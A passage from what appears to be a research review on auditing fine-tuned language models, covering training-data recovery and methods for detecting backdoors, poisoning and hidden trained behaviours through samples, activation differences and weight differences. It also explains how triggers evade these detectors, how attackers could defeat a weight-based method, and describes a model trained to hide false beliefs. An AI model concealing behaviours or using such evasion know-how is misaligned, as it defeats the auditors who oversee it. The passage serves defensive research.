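The paper's summary reports its most favourable result, which is on AG News. On IMDB, where guessing would score 50%, SELECT closed only a third of the gap left by random passages.

They also tested ordinary next-token training on web pages from the MSMARCO collection. For Llama 3.2 3B, perplexity was 3.3 with random documents, 2.3 with SELECT, and 2.0 with the real data, though the paper is inconsistent about which corpus was the real data and which was the pool. For the 1B model, perplexity fell from 4.15 with random documents to 2.61 with SELECT. Choosing the documents with the lowest perplexity, which requires only one model, did almost as well on the 1B model (2.63) but was clearly worse on the 3B model (2.76).

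The selected documents taught the model the right behaviour but resembled the originals hardly more than a random sample did. Morris and colleagues measured how far apart two datasets were in meaning, using a score that fell to 0.685 when they replaced all the selected documents with real ones. On AG News, SELECT scored 1.07, compared with 1.11 for random passages. In the MSMARCO experiments, no method changed the score by more than 0.002.

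The pool also limits SELECT, which can only choose documents that are in it. With a larger pool of 100,000 documents, the IMDB classifier reached 75.6% when the pool contained IMDB reviews, 67.5% with Rotten Tomatoes reviews and 64.8% with Wikipedia. Sampling text from the model itself avoids the limits of a fixed pool, but the samples will lack whatever the model can't generate.

SELECT can't recover pretraining data in practice. It would need the model's random initial weights as $\theta_0$, and developers seldom publish those. Even with them, the difference between the initial and final weights would combine the effects of trillions of tokens over a path that is far from straight, and the direction of the first few steps would be a poor guide to where it ended. Pythia's developers published both the initial weights and the data, so someone could test how quickly the method stops working.

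The method suits models such as Llama 3 and DeepSeek-R1, whose developers released the weights from before and after post-training. It complements self-sampling, which is better justified for base models. A researcher could combine samples from the base model with public documents that SELECT chooses for the post-training stage. No one appears to have published results from fitting a probe, lens or SAE on documents chosen this way. Selecting documents would probably distort how often an SAE's features appear.

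Several other methods use the same pair of models to find out what fine-tuning taught, without looking for documents:

- *Narrow Finetuning Leaves Clearly Readable Traces in Activation Differences* (2025) subtracts the original model's activations from the fine-tuned model's on the first five tokens of unrelated text. The average difference reveals the subject of the fine-tuning, and adding it back while the model writes pushes the output towards that subject.
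- *Diff Mining* (2026) compares the scores the two models give to each possible next token and lists the tokens that fine-tuning promoted most.
- *Learning to Interpret Weight Differences in Language Models* (2025) trains an add-on that lets a fine-tuned model describe in words how it differs from the original.

Fine-tuning on a narrow subject probably leaves clearer traces than the broad post-training of a commercial assistant. Where the traces are readable, though, researchers can use them to check self-sampled text for gaps. If the comparison points to a subject missing from the fine-tuned model's samples, they can add prompts or documents about it before fitting a tool.

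## Behaviour that ordinary samples do not show

Safety auditors often need to find a behaviour that a model learned from a small part of its training data and shows only under rare conditions. The standard test case is a backdoor, in which a particular phrase, the trigger, makes the model do something it otherwise doesn't, such as comply with harmful requests. An attacker can install a backdoor by adding examples of it to the training data.

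### How often a trigger appears in samples

Suppose a trigger is five tokens long, and the model gives each token a probability of 1 in 1,000 after the ones before it. The expected number of triggers in 100 million sampled tokens is

$$10^8 \times (10^{-3})^5 = 10^{-7}$$

or 0.0000001, compared with about 100 for the one-in-a-million feature considered earlier. To expect a single trigger, a researcher would have to sample $10^{15}$ tokens, about 200 times the general pretraining text of the largest Olmicro model. An SAE fitted on the samples would have no examples from which to learn a feature for the trigger.

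Public web text has the same gap if the attacker made the phrase up. Even the real training text may not help. *The Trigger in the Haystack* (Bullwinkel, Severi et al., 2026) cites evidence that a nearly constant number of poisoned examples is enough to compromise even a large model. Suppose an attacker places 500 documents of 1,000 tokens each in a corpus of 5 trillion tokens. A random sample of 100 million tokens would contain 0.01 of them on average, so the SAE would almost certainly miss the backdoor even if Q matched P perfectly.

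The tools work well when researchers have enough triggered examples. In *LLM Forensics* (2026), SAE features almost perfectly separated triggered prompts from controls in models that switched from English to French or German after a fixed phrase. In *Watch the Weights*, Zhong and Raghunathan (2025) looked for the directions along which a backdoored model's activations varied most. The top two directions separated triggered from untriggered prompts when the data included 313 triggered prompts, but not when it included 10. Probes built from pairs of contrasting sentences didn't cleanly separate them either, much as lie detectors trained on some kinds of lie failed on others.

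### Samples that contain the trigger anyway

The calculation assumes that the model writes the trigger no more often than any other unlikely string. Training on poisoned examples can make this false, because the model may memorise them. Bullwinkel and colleagues at Microsoft built a scanner that samples a few hundred texts from a suspect model, looks for recurring strings and tests whether any of them change the model's behaviour.

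The scanner detected 36 of 41 models with a backdoor that made them repeat a fixed sentence, and raised no false alarms on 13 clean models. It also detected five of six models with a backdoor for writing insecure code. It often worked without the exact trigger phrase, because part of a trigger can activate the behaviour. But all these models had learned their backdoors in fine-tuning, where poisoned examples can make up a far larger share of the data than in pretraining.

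Sampling may work less well for triggers that aren't fixed strings. In *Detecting Hidden Behaviors in LLMs via Activation-matched Finetuning*, Haselhorst, Flek and Mai (2026) trained models with backdoors triggered by kinds of message, such as an obsessive declaration of love for Harry Potter. About 5% of the training examples contained the trigger, but they found only weak evidence of memorisation when they tried the scanner on one of their own backdoors.

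Their own method fine-tunes a clean model to reproduce the suspect model's activations on roughly 10,000 ordinary prompts. Since these prompts almost never include the trigger, the clean model learns to imitate the suspect model's normal processing but not the hidden behaviour. The researchers then run both models on other prompts and rank the prompts by how much the activations differ.

For the Harry Potter model, the difference on triggering prompts was about 204 standard deviations above the average for harmless ones, compared with about 4 for near misses. Across eight backdoored models, the rankings of prompt groups scored between 0.40 and 0.85, where 1 means that the most relevant groups came first. Random rankings scored between 0.17 and 0.31. The model with the lowest score had an arbitrary string as its trigger, and little in ordinary text resembles such a string. The researchers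 had also specified a few of the trigger-related groups by hand, so an auditor using an ordinary collection of prompts might do worse.

A model's own samples could be a bad choice of ordinary text for this method. If they included triggered examples, the clean model would learn the hidden behaviour too, and the difference would shrink.

### Subtracting the earlier model

*Narrow Finetuning Leaves Clearly Readable Traces in Activation Differences*, first released in October 2025, provides the strongest evidence that unrelated text can reveal hidden training. It covers 33 models fine-tuned from seven others, which had 1 billion to 32 billion parameters. Twenty had learned false facts from synthetic documents, six had been trained on harmful advice, six had been trained to hide a secret word, and one had picked up a preference for cats from number sequences.

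They compared each model's middle-layer activations with its predecessor's on the first five tokens of 10,000 ordinary pretraining texts. GPT-5 received lists of tokens related to the average differences, along with text the model wrote when steered by them, and had to work out what the fine-tuning was about:

| Information available to GPT-5 | Broad subject identified | Most details identified |
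|---|---|---|
| Activation differences, no prompts to the models | 82% | 24% |
| Activation differences, up to 5 prompts | 91% | 30% |
| No activation differences, up to 50 prompts | 39% | 1% |

The second column gives the share of models on which GPT-5 scored at least 2 out of 5, and the third the share on which it scored at least 4.

The earlier model does much of the work here. For a text $x$, the difference between the two models' activations can be written as

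$$h_{\text{after}}(x) - h_{\text{before}}(x) = b + c(x)$$

where $b$ is a shift that fine-tuning adds whatever the text, and $c(x)$ is the part that depends on the text. Averaging the fine-tuned model's activations alone would mix $b$ with everything typical of the start of a web page. Because both models read the same text, subtraction removes that shared part. It also makes the choice of text less important, so the model's own samples would probably reveal $b$ about as well.

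The experimenters explain $b$ as a form of overfitting. If every training document is about baking, a model can lower its loss by always favouring text about baking. To test this, they replaced the fine-tuned model's activations along the shift with the earlier model's. Loss on the fine-tuning documents rose for all three models tested, and loss on ordinary text fell for two of them.

The same explanation implies a limit on what the method can find. Adding one ordinary document for every ten fine-tuning documents greatly weakened the traces, and when the amounts were equal, GPT-5's average scores no longer exceeded 2. Broad chat training left little or no detectable trace. The experimenters therefore warn against treating narrowly trained test models as realistic stand-ins for models that have had ordinary post-training.

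A backdoor is even harder to detect, because its effect belongs in $c(x)$, which is large only when the trigger is present. Averaging over ordinary text recovers the constant shift $b$, which is likely to be small if the attacker mixes many normal examples into the training data. Ordinary instructions made up 90% of Haselhorst and colleagues' backdoor training data. The success with narrowly trained models is therefore weak evidence that activation differences would expose a backdoor like theirs.

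Comparing the two models' token scores works better on mixed data than comparing their activations. *Diff Mining* found more relevant tokens this way at every mixture, including two parts ordinary text to one part fine-tuning documents. It also examined a version of Llama 3.3 70B that researchers had trained to hold 52 false beliefs about what AI reward models prefer, then trained further to hide them. On ordinary web text, the most strongly promoted tokens included ones related to at least a third of the beliefs. "Chocolate", for example, corresponded to a belief that reward models prefer recipes containing chocolate.

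The choice of text still mattered. Multilingual text brought out colour words, which matched a belief about answers in Spanish, while mathematics problems brought out "odds", which matched a belief about how to write probabilities. If a model seldom writes Spanish unprompted, its samples could easily miss the belief about Spanish answers. The figure of a third is also generous, because the researchers already had the list of beliefs. An auditor who saw only the token "math" would be unlikely to guess that the model thinks answers should reassure users that mathematics is difficult.

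A researcher can also use the difference between the models while generating text. Goodfire's *Discovering Undesired Rare Behaviors via Model Diff Amplification* exaggerates what fine-tuning changed so that rare behaviours appear more often. *Amplify, Locate, Estimate (ALE) on Rare-Failure Rates of Fine-Tuned LLMs* (2026) reverses the change to bring back failures that fine-tuning suppressed. These samples are deliberately unlike Q, so they may supply examples of a behaviour, but they don't show how common it is unless the researcher corrects for the amplification. Too much amplification also makes the text incoherent.

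### Reading the change in the weights

Subtracting the weights themselves avoids choosing a text, at least at first. If fine-tuning changes a weight matrix by $\Delta W$, then for an input activation $a$ it changes the output by

$$\Delta W a = \sum_i \sigma_i\,(v_i \cdot a)\,u_i$$

This is the singular value decomposition, which breaks the change into parts. Each part detects a direction $v_i$ in the input and writes a direction $u_i$ to the output, with strength $\sigma_i$. Zhong and Raghunathan took the 20 strongest output directions from each of two matrices in every layer. Their monitor, WeightWatch, records the range of cosine similarities between each direction and the model's activations on normal traffic. It then flags any text that produces a similarity outside one of these ranges.

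In eight of the nine combinations of trigger and training method tested, the monitor flagged at least 93% of triggered conversations. In the ninth it flagged only 67%. False alarms stayed below 1% in all nine. The trigger words for the ninth model included "2024" and "OpenAI", which were common in the chats used to set the normal ranges, and the result improved greatly with different words. Although the directions came from the weights alone, the thresholds depended on those chats.

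Setting the thresholds can also take a lot of text. After $n-1$ normal texts, the chance that the next one sets a new maximum for a given direction is about $1/n$, as is the chance that it sets a new minimum. With $t$ directions, the false alarm rate is therefore at most about $2t/n$. A 32-layer model has 1,280 directions, so guaranteeing a rate below 1% would take about 256,000 texts, although the actual rate may be much lower. The guarantee holds only if later traffic comes from the same distribution. Ranges set on a model's own samples might be too narrow for users' messages and cause many more false alarms.

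Text is also needed to find out what a direction means. Zhong and Raghunathan ran a million chats through three commercial and academic models and read the chats with the most extreme values along a direction. This showed that Qwen 2.5 7B used emoji unusually often, in 50% of suitable replies, compared with 26% for OLMo and 6% for Llama. But a trigger that is missing from the chats can't appear among the extremes. The method also missed some subjects in the fine-tuning data. About 2–4% of OLMo's fine-tuning data was political, yet none of the labelled directions was about politics.

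Khilar (2026), in *A Backdoor Trigger Is Legible in Fine-Tune Weights*, looks for a backdoor's trigger without running the suspect model. The method measures how strongly the weight change acts on each token in the vocabulary. These scores are nearly useless on their own because they mostly reflect the base model. The token rankings from two unrelated clean fine-tunes had a correlation of 0.78. Khilar therefore compares each token's score with its scores in several clean fine-tunes of the same base model.

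The top-ranked token was part of the trigger for all 14 ordinary backdoors in two small models of about 360 million parameters each. However, an attacker who knows the method can defeat it without weakening the backdoor. Restoring all the examined weights to their original values left the backdoor 97% effective, so the method detects a by-product of the training rather than the backdoor's mechanism. Results on small models may not carry over to larger ones. Khilar cites another weight-based detector whose AUROC fell from 1.00 on a 1.5-billion-parameter model to 0.65 on a 7-billion-parameter one.

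### What each approach needs

Most of these methods become much weaker without another model to compare against. When Zhong and Raghunathan applied their decomposition to the fine-tuned weights instead of the difference between the fine-tuned and base weights, detection was perfect for some models and close to random for others.

In *ToxScreen*, Hughes, Xing and colleagues (2026) tested whether an auditor could find the triggers in about 800 backdoored models. The auditor has the weights and knows which behaviour to look for, but has no training data and no clean model. Three methods that used gradients to search for the trigger never found it, though they found other inputs that made the models misbehave. Trying about 24,000 tokens one by one identified the trigger wherever the backdoor was effective, but the researchers had added the trigger to the list. An auditor would have to guess it,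 and 24,000 tokens can form about $8 \times 10^{21}$ five-token phrases.

| Approach | Text needed | Other models needed | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sampling for memorised examples | None | None | Backdoors whose training examples the model didn't memorise |
| Activation or token-score differences | General text | Earlier checkpoint | Behaviour that causes no shift on that text |
| Monitoring weight-difference directions | Normal traffic | Earlier checkpoint | Triggers common in that traffic |
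| Ranking tokens by weight difference | None | Earlier checkpoint and several clean fine-tunes | Attackers who know the method |
| Imitating the suspect with a clean model | Ordinary prompts, and test prompts close to the trigger | A clean model, possibly from another family | Triggers with no close neighbours |
| Searching for inputs that cause a known behaviour | Prompts that test for it | None | Long triggers and unsuspected behaviours |

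An earlier checkpoint helps only if it doesn't contain the backdoor. If an attacker poisoned the pretraining data, the base model and its post-trained version may both contain it, and subtracting one from the other could remove the evidence. Auditors would then need a checkpoint from before the poisoning, which developers of closed-data models seldom publish. Reading the weights alone can't guarantee that auditors will find a backdoor either. Khilar notes that cryptographers have proved, for certain kinds of network, that someone who constructs the weights directly can hide a backdoor from any efficient auditor. Those proofs don't cover backdoors that a model learns from poisoned data.
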